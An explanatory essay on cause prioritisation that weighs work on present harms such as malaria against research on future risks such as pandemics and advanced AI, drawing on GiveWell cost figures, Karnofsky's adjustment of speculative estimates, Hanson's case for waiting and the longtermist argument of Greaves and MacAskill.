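# Present problems and future problems: how to compare the impact of work on each

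## What is being compared

Cause prioritisation means comparing social problems to decide where money or labour will do the most good. Governments, charities and research funders all do it in some form. Much of the recent writing on it comes from effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011 and whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as possible. They repeatedly disagree about whether to act on harms that people suffer today and understand fairly well, or to research harms that may arrive later, perhaps in a form nobody has yet seen.

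The usual shorthand, "short-term problems versus long-term research", conflates when a problem causes harm with whether a person acts on the problem or studies it. People both act on and study present problems, and they do the same for future ones.

| | Harm happening now | Harm still to come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting | Handing out bed nets against malaria | Building a stockpile for the next pandemic |
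| Studying | Trialling a better malaria vaccine | Research on risks from AI systems that nobody has built yet |

Both examples in the left-hand column concern malaria, a parasitic disease spread by mosquitoes. The World Health Organization estimates that there were 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, mostly among African children under five, according to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*. Insecticide-treated nets are an old and cheap remedy. *Ending malaria in Africa* (Fatade, 2026) reports that buying and delivering one costs between $4 and $7. Vaccines also exist, but each attacks the parasite at only one stage of its life. The University of Oxford and its partners in Burkina Faso are therefore testing a combination that attacks it in both the liver and the blood, in a trial on young children that began in December 2025. Malaria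 is killing people now, but the trial is research and may fail.

In the right-hand column, the United States has kept a national stockpile of medicines, vaccines and antidotes since 1999, as ASPR (2026), the federal agency for health emergencies, describes. In Britain, the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* includes a promise to go on replenishing stocks of protective equipment. Nobody knows which pathogen these supplies will meet, or when. As for AI, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define the whole field of AI safety as concerned, exclusively or mainly, with catastrophic harms from future systems. (That is too narrow for a field in which many people study models already in use, but it describes the bottom right-hand box well.)

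These categories overlap. A bed net hung today prevents an infection next month, so strictly speaking all prevention is about the future. Research also leads to action when it succeeds. *Efficacy and Response of R21/Matrix-M in Malaria Vaccine* (Ur Rehman, Nnaemeka et al., 2026) traces one of the current vaccines from a trial of 4,878 children in four African countries to a World Health Organization recommendation in October 2023. By the end of 2025, 24 countries had made malaria vaccines part of routine immunisation, according to TRT World.

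Still, the table is useful, because most arguments compare nets, in its top left-hand box, with AI research, in its bottom right. These differ both in how soon the benefit comes and in how likely the work is to succeed, so a preference for nets doesn't show which difference matters to the person. Someone who dislikes waiting for the benefit should also be unenthusiastic about the stockpile, while someone who dislikes work that may come to nothing should be unenthusiastic about the vaccine trial.

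Present-focused work is work meant to reduce harms that are happening now or are already well understood, so it includes both the vaccine trial and the nets. Future-focused work is work, usually research, meant to reduce harms that have not yet occurred and may take a new form. The stockpile falls somewhere between them, since the next pandemic has not happened but pandemics are familiar.

### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

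The terms "near-term" and "long-term" also cause confusion. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected definitions of both terms from writing on AI ethics and found that the definitions drew on four different dimensions.

| Dimension | A "near-term" issue | A "long-term" issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | arises from technology that exists today | arises only with much more advanced technology |
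| Impacts | affects society now or very soon | affects society far into the future |
| Certainty | is fairly certain and well understood | is uncertain and speculative |
| Extremity | may be of any size | may be extremely large |

Each of these is a matter of degree. The first two concern time, but Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better seen as motives, since some people choose a problem because they can be sure of it and others because so much is at stake. Writers switch between the rows without noticing. One careers guide from 2017 defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those society is grappling with today, but defined long-term issues by capabilities, as those that arise mainly once AI is far more advanced. An issue can also be near on one row and distant on another. If algorithms now in use made some inequality permanent, for example, existing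 technology would have consequences that last for generations.

People who use different rows can argue at length without contradicting each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. But Bostrom had argued about how extreme the outcome might be, and two other researchers pointed out in reply that his argument did not require superhuman AI to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the two men as differing over whether work on the problem was important and feasible *today*. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. He was doubting that anyone could do useful work on the problem yet at least as much as he was saying that advanced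 AI is far off, so a forecast of faster progress would answer only half of his objection.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how Aidan Gomez, the head of an AI company, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them all with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. But "existential" describes how extreme a risk is, "long-term" describes when it would occur, and "tangible" describes how certain it is, so a risk could be existential and five years away. People on the other side of the debate also treat different terms as synonyms, such as "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential".

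Such misreadings probably get little correction in print. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which traditionally studies harms already happening, and AI safety, which traditionally anticipates future ones. A language model scored how far each paper dealt with the other field's concerns, and 95.4% were classed as not engaging with them. This is weaker evidence of a feud than it looks, since a paper that proposes a new measure of fairness may have no reason to mention AI safety. But it does suggest that few people check what the other side means. As a modest remedy, Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that writers say which sense they intend and state the beliefs behind that choice.

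### Where one more unit of effort does most good

The standard way to compare a project that is certain to succeed with one that might fail is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a nine in ten chance of saving nobody, has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a project certain to save 100. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, follows this convention. It gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction in it, but acknowledges that someone averse to risk might not value the two equally. Without some convention like this, it would be hard to justify funding research, which often fails, over a more reliable option such as bed nets.

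The funder needs to know the value of the *next* million, which may be very different from the average value of the millions before it. Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of money or labour, given what others already do. In a village where every bed already has a mosquito net, one more net does almost no good, even if the first nets saved many lives. Counterfactual impact, a related concept, is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. A donor who pays for vaccinations that the government was about to pay for saves the government money, but may not change how many people get vaccinated.

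Marginal value usually falls as work accumulates, because people take the best opportunities first. This tendency is called diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends treatments first to regions with the most malaria and the least medicine, so later donations go to regions where the same sum saves fewer lives. Returns have also diminished over decades. An estimate cited by 80,000 Hours suggests that in the 2000s, vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for roughly $300 at 2025 prices. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

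How fast do returns fall? 80,000 Hours thinks the likeliest pattern is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort buys the same amount of progress. If progress equals *k* log *R*, where *R* is the resources spent so far and *k* is a constant, then the next dollar buys about *k*/*R*, and a problem with ten times the funding yields a tenth as much per extra dollar. (Very small fields, with fewer than about a hundred people, may be an exception, and enjoy rising returns for a while.)

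Diminishing returns work differently for action and research. Bed nets last about two years, so the value of the next net depends on spending within that period. A vaccine needs inventing only once, so the value of further research depends on all the research ever done on it. An old research problem therefore stays crowded even after its funding ends, while extra work on a new one achieves the most at the start.

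Scale, neglectedness and tractability are the three parts of a rough test that puts these ideas together. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little work the problem receives relative to its size; in the arithmetic it enters as the percentage by which one more dollar would enlarge the existing effort. 80,000 Hours defines the terms so that they multiply:

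good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

In an invented example, solving a disease would give people 10 million more years of healthy life, the world spends $100 million a year on it, and doubling spending would solve 1% of the problem. Another $1 million is a 1% increase, which would solve roughly 0.01% of the problem and add about 1,000 healthy years. If the world already spent $1 billion a year, the same $1 million would add about 100. Tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score because it is a forecast. Scale is also a forecast when the harm has not happened yet.

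So the question to settle is where one more unit of effort does most good. Which problem is *worst* is a separate question, and it is easy to answer that one by mistake. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health comes from ageing in some way, and only a handful of institutes study how to prevent its causes. It might still be a poor place for an extra year of work, 80,000 Hours notes, because many scientists think it very hard to solve. The same distinction runs through the dispute about present and future. Someone can agree that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than malaria and go on buying nets, on the ground that nobody knows how to prevent the catastrophe. Someone else can be horrified by malaria and fund AI research anyway, on the ground that malaria already receives $3.9 billion a year. (That sum, as TRT World reports, is less than half of the target for 2025, so malaria is hardly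 a problem with nothing left to buy.)

### How much the future counts

The arithmetic above does not settle whether a benefit in a hundred years is worth as much as one today. Time discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At a rate of 3% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a life saved today. There are ordinary reasons to discount money, such as the likelihood that later recipients will be richer, but discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later is contested.

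An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Permanence separates it from other disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as catastrophic rather than existential because societies recovered.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. As *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) explains, calls for long-term thinking about poverty or the climate usually concern the coming decades, or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists take seriously effects thousands or even millions of years away. A longtermist might fund work to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of people who would live in the year 10,000. Strong longtermism goes further and holds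 that effects on the far future matter most. According to *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023), the standard argument for longtermism rests on the present marginal value of reducing a small set of risks. People can also do future-focused work without being longtermists; for example, a researcher who expects dangerous AI within ten years may be thinking mostly of her own children.

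Neartermism is the view that altruists should choose mainly by the nearer and more predictable effects of their actions. A neartermist might buy bed nets because clinic records will show within a year or two whether they worked. Some people it describes dislike the label. *Global health and wellbeing*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the complaint that such names put too much weight on discounting the future and too little on quick feedback and tangible results. The complaint seems fair, because a person can care as much about someone born in the year 3000 as about a neighbour and doubt only that anybody knows how to help.

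People who favour present-focused work think the next dollar or year of labour does the most good where the harm is visible and the remedy has a track record. People who favour future-focused research think it does the most good where few others are working and the possible loss is greatest. Others reject the choice because they think the same work can often serve both purposes, or that a society can and should pay for both.

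## The case for acting on problems we already understand

People who favour working on present problems usually start by arguing that we understand them better. We know who is at risk of malaria, how it spreads and what stops it, and researchers have measured how many deaths bed nets prevent. We know less about the next pandemic, and less still about an AI system that nobody has built.

### What it costs to save a life

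The best-known figures come from GiveWell (2021), an American organisation that searches for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply. On a page last updated in November 2025, it estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the programme. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* also grades the evidence behind each one.

| Programme | Cost of delivering it | Cost per life saved | Evidence |
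| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | Very strong |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | Exceptionally strong |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 | Exceptionally strong |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | Exceptionally strong |

A $7 course of malaria medicine works out to $4,000 per life saved because most of the children who take it would have survived anyway. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) gives the steps of the calculation for Nigeria. Each monthly round of medicine costs $1.37 and the average child gets 4.4 rounds, so protecting one child for a season costs about $6. GiveWell then estimates how many young children would otherwise die of malaria, counts the 70% of those deaths that fall in the months when malaria spreads most, and assumes that the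 medicine prevents 46% of them. The medicine therefore prevents about a third of a year's malaria deaths among the children who take it. GiveWell also adjusts for the possibility that other funders may move their money elsewhere once a donor steps in. In a 2024 estimate, the result was about $3,000 per life saved, or one life for about every 500 children treated.

The figures in the table average many estimates like this one. GiveWell takes a weighted average of the grants it directed to each programme from 2022 to 2024 and rounds it up to the nearest $500, because it doesn't think its models can detect differences of a few hundred dollars. Individual grants vary a good deal. In March 2024 GiveWell made one grant for malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, at around $3,500 per life saved, and another in Togo at $6,500, where treating each child cost twice as much. It also expects the cost per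 life saved to rise as returns diminish. Its estimate that $1.45 billion given since 2009 will save about 340,000 lives comes from trials and mortality statistics rather than a count of survivors, and GiveWell says these methods often yield highly uncertain results. This is still far more evidence than anyone has for work on a threat that has never occurred.

Critics answer that demanding measurement may favor small problems. Researchers can test bed nets by comparing villages that have them with villages that don't, but they can't run a similar comparison for nuclear war. A donor who insists on a trial therefore rules out some of the largest problems before considering their size. The same requirement would have excluded most of the research that produced today's proven remedies. Edward Jenner, for example, had no track record when he began work on a smallpox vaccine.

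How serious this is depends on how strictly a donor applies the test. Malaria is a large problem, and GiveWell also supports programmes beyond the four in the table. In a single year, it directed about $303 million, 71% of the total, to other programmes, including malnutrition treatment, syphilis screening and cleaner water. Still, all of these programmes address health or nutrition, and it would be surprising if the problems that are easiest to measure were also the ones where money does the most good.

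### Why a much larger estimate can be worth less

In a rough calculation, work to prevent human extinction can easily come out hundreds of times better than malaria nets. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should not take such a result at face value, even if whoever made it was as likely to guess too low as too high.

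His simplest illustration comes from online reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate applied this intuition by scoring every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Under that rule, three perfect reviews earn a beer a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 earn it 4.70.

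Charities have no such count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the spread of the possible errors instead. A donor begins with a prior, meaning what she expected before she saw the estimate, given how much good such actions usually do. Both the prior and the estimate have a variance (the square of the standard deviation), which is larger the less sure she is. If both follow the bell-shaped normal curve, her best guess is an average of the two in which each counts in proportion to its precision, or 1 divided by its variance:

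best guess = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units she uses to measure good. The formula then simplifies to the estimate divided by (1 + error variance). She compares a well-tested programme with a speculative one whose estimate is 100 times larger, but so rough that the true figure could easily be zero or 200.

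| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Best guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-tested programme | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Speculative programme | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

After the adjustment, the speculative programme looks 80 times worse. Her prior makes a true value of 100 almost impossible, so she should suspect a mistake. The speculative programme would rank higher only if the standard deviation of its error were below about 11, and nobody claims that much accuracy for a guess about human extinction.

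Many people try to be cautious by dividing a speculative estimate by some round number, but Karnofsky thinks this usually reduces it far too little. Suppose a claim is for a million units, again with an error as large as the claim. Someone who allows a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still values it at 100 units, whereas the formula gives about a millionth of a unit. Karnofsky used the formula to deal with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. A naive expected-value calculation favours paying if the number is large enough, but under the formula, paying becomes less worthwhile as the threat gets more extreme.

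A related problem arises even without wild claims. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will usually get less than she expected, even if no estimate is biased. If ten options are all worth nothing and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. Rough estimates are more likely than careful ones to come out highest by luck.

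In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect to score lower on the next. But he said this affects how to calculate expected value and is no reason to stop maximising it. He also denied that a normal or log-normal distribution fits cases like the mugging.

The shape of the curve matters a lot. People usually get these estimates by multiplying several uncertain numbers together, so it is more natural to measure errors in factors of ten than in units. Karnofsky says his method extends to this case if it is applied to logarithms. Suppose a typical programme scores 1, the standard deviation among programmes is a factor of ten, and a well-tested programme reliably scores 10. After adjustment, a speculative estimate of 1,000 falls below the tested programme's score only if the standard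 deviation of its error exceeds a factor of about 26. This compares medians, and comparing means would favour the speculative programme more. The odd result that a bigger claim is worth less also disappears, as long as the error stays the same size in factors of ten.

The choice of prior also matters. David Barry, another commenter, took a raw estimate of about $100 per life for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed it described the best 5% of them. The prior expectation is then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ only by a factor of ten. He thought GiveWell assumed something like the wider range and Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate, assumed the narrower one.

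Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't usefully write down his own prior for charities, and preferred to state his intuitions openly. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why rough estimates deserve a discount than for setting the size of that discount. It can still favor speculative work when several unrelated lines of analysis agree, because their agreement reduces the error in the estimate. In practice, donors tend to apply the idea less formally. GiveWell (2017) gives significant weight to a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence, alongside its estimated cost-effectiveness.

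### Seeing failure and changing course

People working on a present problem can also find out if they were wrong. GiveWell, for example, has begun reviewing its grants two or three years after making them to see how far they met expectations. A project to prevent a catastrophe in 2080 can't be checked this way, because if the catastrophe never comes, nobody will know whether the project helped prevent it.

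An early full statement of this position is by Wildeford (2013), in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, which he wrote under his earlier name, Peter Hurford. He granted a great deal to the other side. He agreed that the far future is by far the most important thing to consider, and that people can influence it. He just didn't think they could do so reliably, and he planned to go back to funding GiveWell's top charities, whose near-term benefits were clear even if their long-term effects were not. (Philosophers have since proposed a decision rule called bracketing, which would set aside the effects one is clueless about.)

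Wildeford's main evidence was what happened when people checked promising ideas. GiveWell once ranked a charity called VillageReach first and estimated that it saved a life for under $1,000, then revised the figure repeatedly until it wasn't sure that the charity had had any effect. A published estimate for treating children for worms was wrong by a factor of about 100, far more than the factor of 26 that would undo the case for the speculative programme above. An American literacy scheme for parents and children, which sounds almost certain to help, had no effect on literacy. People found these mistakes because they could measure the work. Wildeford saw no reason to expect fewer mistakes in work that can't be measured, and cited research by James Shanteau suggesting that experts judge well when they get feedback and poorly when they don't.

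He also thought that certain biases make speculative projects look better than they are. People are optimistic about their own plans, overrate their control over events, and misjudge long chains of steps. For example, a plan that depends on ten independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has only a 35% chance of working. He acknowledged that other biases have the opposite effect, but he expected the favorable ones to do more harm where there are no results to correct them.

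One of his arguments is weaker than it looks. He imagined a lottery in which a $2 ticket might win $100, but the odds are known only to lie between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10, and he found the bet uninviting. But the ticket is worth buying at any odds better than 1 in 50, which covers most of that range. If every chance in the range is equally likely, the ticket is worth about $5. His reluctance looks like ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, which he lists in the same essay among the biases against speculative causes. The example would work better if the range ran down to one in a billion, as it might for a project to prevent extinction.

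Readers argued with him at length, and he changed his mind on several points. In a sequel, *Follow up to Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes*, he wrote that ignoring unproven causes would be wrong and that no fixed threshold of evidence separates them from proven ones. He argued that when people are very uncertain, they should spend money to learn what works before committing to whatever currently looks best. He stopped giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, and decided to put all his donations toward assessing impact.

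After this revision, the argument from feedback counts partly against nets. Researchers had already run 22 randomised trials of them, and Wildeford doubted that a 23rd would be worth its cost unless it tested something more specific than whether nets work. We may therefore have the least left to learn from the work with the best feedback. He also came to think that organisations produce useful information in the course of their ordinary work, which is a reason to fund some speculative ones and see what happens. But he continued to stress that many research projects don't give clear signs of success or failure, and that people can spend decades on them without noticing that they have made no progress. One reader objected on different grounds that the case for scanning the sky for asteroids is fairly straightforward, although nobody will ever run a trial of it. Evidence about a future problem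 can therefore be good even if it doesn't come from having solved that problem.

### Waiting until the threat takes shape

A person might accept that a future threat deserves a great deal of work and still think that now is the wrong time. The economist Robin Hanson took this view of AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He gave two general reasons for waiting. People will know more about the problem later, and they will have more to spend if they save in the meantime. (At a return of 5% a year, for instance, $1 million grows to about $4.3 million in thirty years.)

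Hanson compared early work on AI to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or privacy invasions by the police. They could have founded a field to study nuclear war, but they would have had nothing to study. In his 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he added that controlling past systems has usually depended on detailed knowledge of how they do concrete tasks. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them where passengers are waiting, the firm will soon notice and replace it. Toby Ord, who is far more worried about AI, accepts part of the premise. He uses the term "nearsightedness" to describe how we know less about reducing a threat the further off it is.

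Hanson also thinks premature alarm does harm. If people hear warnings about AI for decades before there is an acute problem, they may learn to dismiss them as scaremongering and ignore the one that matters. He thinks AI takes up too much of the attention of those who think seriously about the future, though he doesn't object to small groups exploring unlikely scenarios on small budgets.

Hanson allows an exception if a single AI might suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. People could only act before that happened, and since nobody knows when it would, work has to start early. So the argument depends on what he calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps. Suppose the expected wait is two hundred years. If everything depends on one unpredictable breakthrough, the chance of it happening next year is 1 in 200, which he agrees is high enough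 to justify doing something now. But if progress comes in thousands of small steps, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter and people will have plenty of warning. He thinks progress has historically come mostly in small steps. In records of the best locomotive of each period, for example, the largest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement.

Hanson's argument for waiting also depends heavily on his forecast. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast suggested. This doesn't refute his general point about timing, but it changes the conclusion. He said a field is worth building when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until people need it. Training researchers and finding out which questions are answerable can easily take ten years, so by Hanson's own test, someone who expects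 dangerous AI within ten years should start now. Some preparatory work can't wait until the threat is visible, because by then it will be too late to do it.

Wildeford's later career roughly follows Hanson's recommendation. In Wildeford's *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session, he said he was focusing on AI risk because he saw it as a large and urgent threat, and that work on it was surprisingly short of money. He gave $1,000 each to three organisations that work on AI policy or long-term risk and to one that campaigns for farm animals, but he still felt "a lot of cluelessness" about how to compare causes. He is now head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which, according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*, seeks bipartisan support for preparing the United States for superintelligent AI. In 2013 he wrote that he looked forward to funding speculative causes once they were better proven,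 so his change of focus need not mean he thinks the essay was wrong when he wrote it.

Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015 and left worried that a movement that could help the world's poorest people was becoming absorbed in speculation about a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he called this view plainly wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he had distrusted anything that took many leaps of imagination. Chris Olah, whom he met at the conference, later more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside. That field would presumably be much younger if everyone had waited for the threat to become obvious.

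This is good evidence that speculative reasoning can work, but it is only one case, and Matthews picked it because it came out well. He also now works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), a grant-maker that has long taken AI risk seriously. He mentions that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, speculated in a similar way and went badly wrong. And the people he met in 2015 could have been right about how fast AI would advance without having done much to make it safer. A donor choosing between funding them and buying malaria nets would have needed to know how much their work would improve safety.

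### The claims of people suffering now

Some people would favour present-focused work even if all these calculations went against it, because they think those suffering now have a special claim on us. A dispute about AI in the spring of 2023 showed this view clearly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. The letter's citations included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and the researchers who wrote that paper were displeased.

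In a statement published on the website of DAIR (2023), an AI research institute, they complained that the letter dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that AI was already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They held the companies that build and deploy these systems responsible, and wanted regulation to make them disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work the companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their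 research*): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The case for acting on problems we already understand rests on more than cost-effectiveness. If a company uses an artist's work without permission, it wrongs her, and many people think the duty to stop a wrong is different in kind from the duty to spend money where it does the most good. The artist can also say what she has lost and what would put it right, while people who don't exist yet can't contradict anyone who claims to speak for them.

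The same reasoning gives less support to malaria nets, because mosquitoes spread malaria and no company is to blame for the disease in the way that a company is to blame for how it trains its models. A donor who cares most about responsibility might well prefer a campaign for AI regulation to a shipment of nets, even if the nets would save more lives. GiveWell and the statement both favour work on present problems, but their reasons could lead to quite different projects.

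One reply is that a company can also be responsible for a harm that hasn't happened yet. If it is training a dangerous system today, it is identifiable and acting now, whenever the victims come to harm. The statement also calls talk of a future utopia or apocalypse a dangerous distraction, but it offers no evidence that concern about future risks has reduced anyone's efforts against present ones, and it supports some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media.

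The other reply is that future people will be just as real as present ones and will suffer just as much. Earlier generations found it natural to discount suffering in distant countries, and most moral philosophers now think they were wrong to. The comparison is fair when it comes to how much future people matter. But we can't ask people who will live in the year 3000 what they need, or come back a year later to see whether they got it, as an aid worker can in a distant country.

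## The case for research on future problems

Future people can't tell us what they need, but there may be so many of them that even a small chance of helping them is worth more than a shipment of bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill make the fullest version of this argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They defend *axiological* strong longtermism, a claim about how good outcomes are, and argue separately for a matching claim about duty. The axiological claim is that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to begin about a hundred years from now. The decisions they mean are about how to use money or a career when nothing restricts the choice of problem.

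### The argument from numbers

The argument needs four premises:

1. The most that $100 can reliably do for people in the next century is about what it does when it buys malaria nets. At $4,000 per life, that is 0.025 lives.
2. A vast number of people, in expectation, will live after us.
3. Some work that we could pay for today would change their prospects in a way that lasts.
4. A benefit counts for as much in ten thousand years as it does tomorrow.

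Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets to represent the best near-term option. They admit that a more speculative project might do more good soon, and they leave out farm animals to avoid comparing species. But they think even a much higher figure for near-term good would hardly affect their result. They also leave out the nets' effects on the far future. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to prevent malaria were also the best way to help people in ten thousand years.

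"The Case for Strong Longtermism" estimates how many people are still to come. If humans last a million years, as a mammal species might, and ten billion people live in each century, the total is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. If humans spread across the galaxy, it could be 10³⁶. That may be very unlikely, but the expected number is an average of all possible futures, weighted by probability, and the largest futures dominate it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of filling the galaxy adds 10³² people, whereas an even chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number. The paper concludes that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. Because many readers will distrust a figure that depends on space travel, it repeats the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with the Earthbound 10¹⁴.

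The effects of most actions fade over time, and perhaps the effects of all actions do. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They respond by pointing to "persistent states", which the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is one, since humans would not evolve again. A world controlled by a single AI system that can copy itself forever might be another. If we can slightly change the odds of entering such a state, the difference lasts as long as the state does. Even if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point saves a million lives in expectation.

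They then estimate what $100 achieves, measured in lives saved or in benefits as valuable:

| | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Search for large asteroids, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the large asteroids that remain | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
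| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Of the options still open to a donor, only work on AI beats nets in every column, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume a chance of at least 0.1% that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, well below the 5% that was the median answer in a survey of AI researchers. They also guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. On these assumptions, $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, so $100 cuts it by 1 in a trillion. Multiplying that by 10¹⁴ future lives gives 100 lives per $100.

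Under the logarithmic version of Karnofsky's adjustment, with the same illustrative numbers as before, an estimate 4,000 times higher than the one for nets falls below the estimate for nets if the standard deviation of its error exceeds a factor of about 80. Someone could easily be that unsure. Greaves and MacAskill also work out a pessimistic case, in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of catastrophes. With 10¹⁴ future people, $100 then saves 0.001 lives, which is 100,000 times fewer than in the earlier estimate and well below the figure for nets. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but accept that this is contentious.

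The premise about time matters just as much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life saved a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life saved today, and Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest rate defeats the argument. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, as do Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. (David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney have raised other doubts, about how long humanity will last and how long our influence will, while some people reach similar priorities by counting only those alive now.)

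So far this is an argument for working on the future in general, and it might support building a bunker as much as funding a laboratory. Research can be worthwhile even if none of the options in the table is any good. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a government is about to spend $1 billion on nets, which would save 250,000 lives, and that a $10 million study has a 10% chance of finding something ten times as effective. The study would save 225,000 more lives in expectation, 90 times as many as spending the same $10 million on nets. This assumes the government acts on the result, without which the study is worth nothing. Greaves and MacAskill point out that to reject the whole position as intractable, a critic has to believe both that every current option is useless and that further research is almost certain not to find a useful one.

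### Why so few people pay for it

People who will be born in two centuries can't vote, lobby or buy anything, so politicians and firms have little reason to serve them. Research would be underfunded even without this problem, because it is a public good. One person can use a result without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who didn't pay, so each country or company would rather let another one pay.

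The United States, which paid for the asteroid search through NASA, has about 4% of the world's population. On the most cautious estimate above, its citizens make up about 1 in 300,000 of the people whose lives depend on avoiding extinction. A government that cares only about its own citizens will therefore ignore nearly all of the benefit, and will pay for the work only if it is very cheap, as the asteroid search was. It had cost $71 million by 2012.

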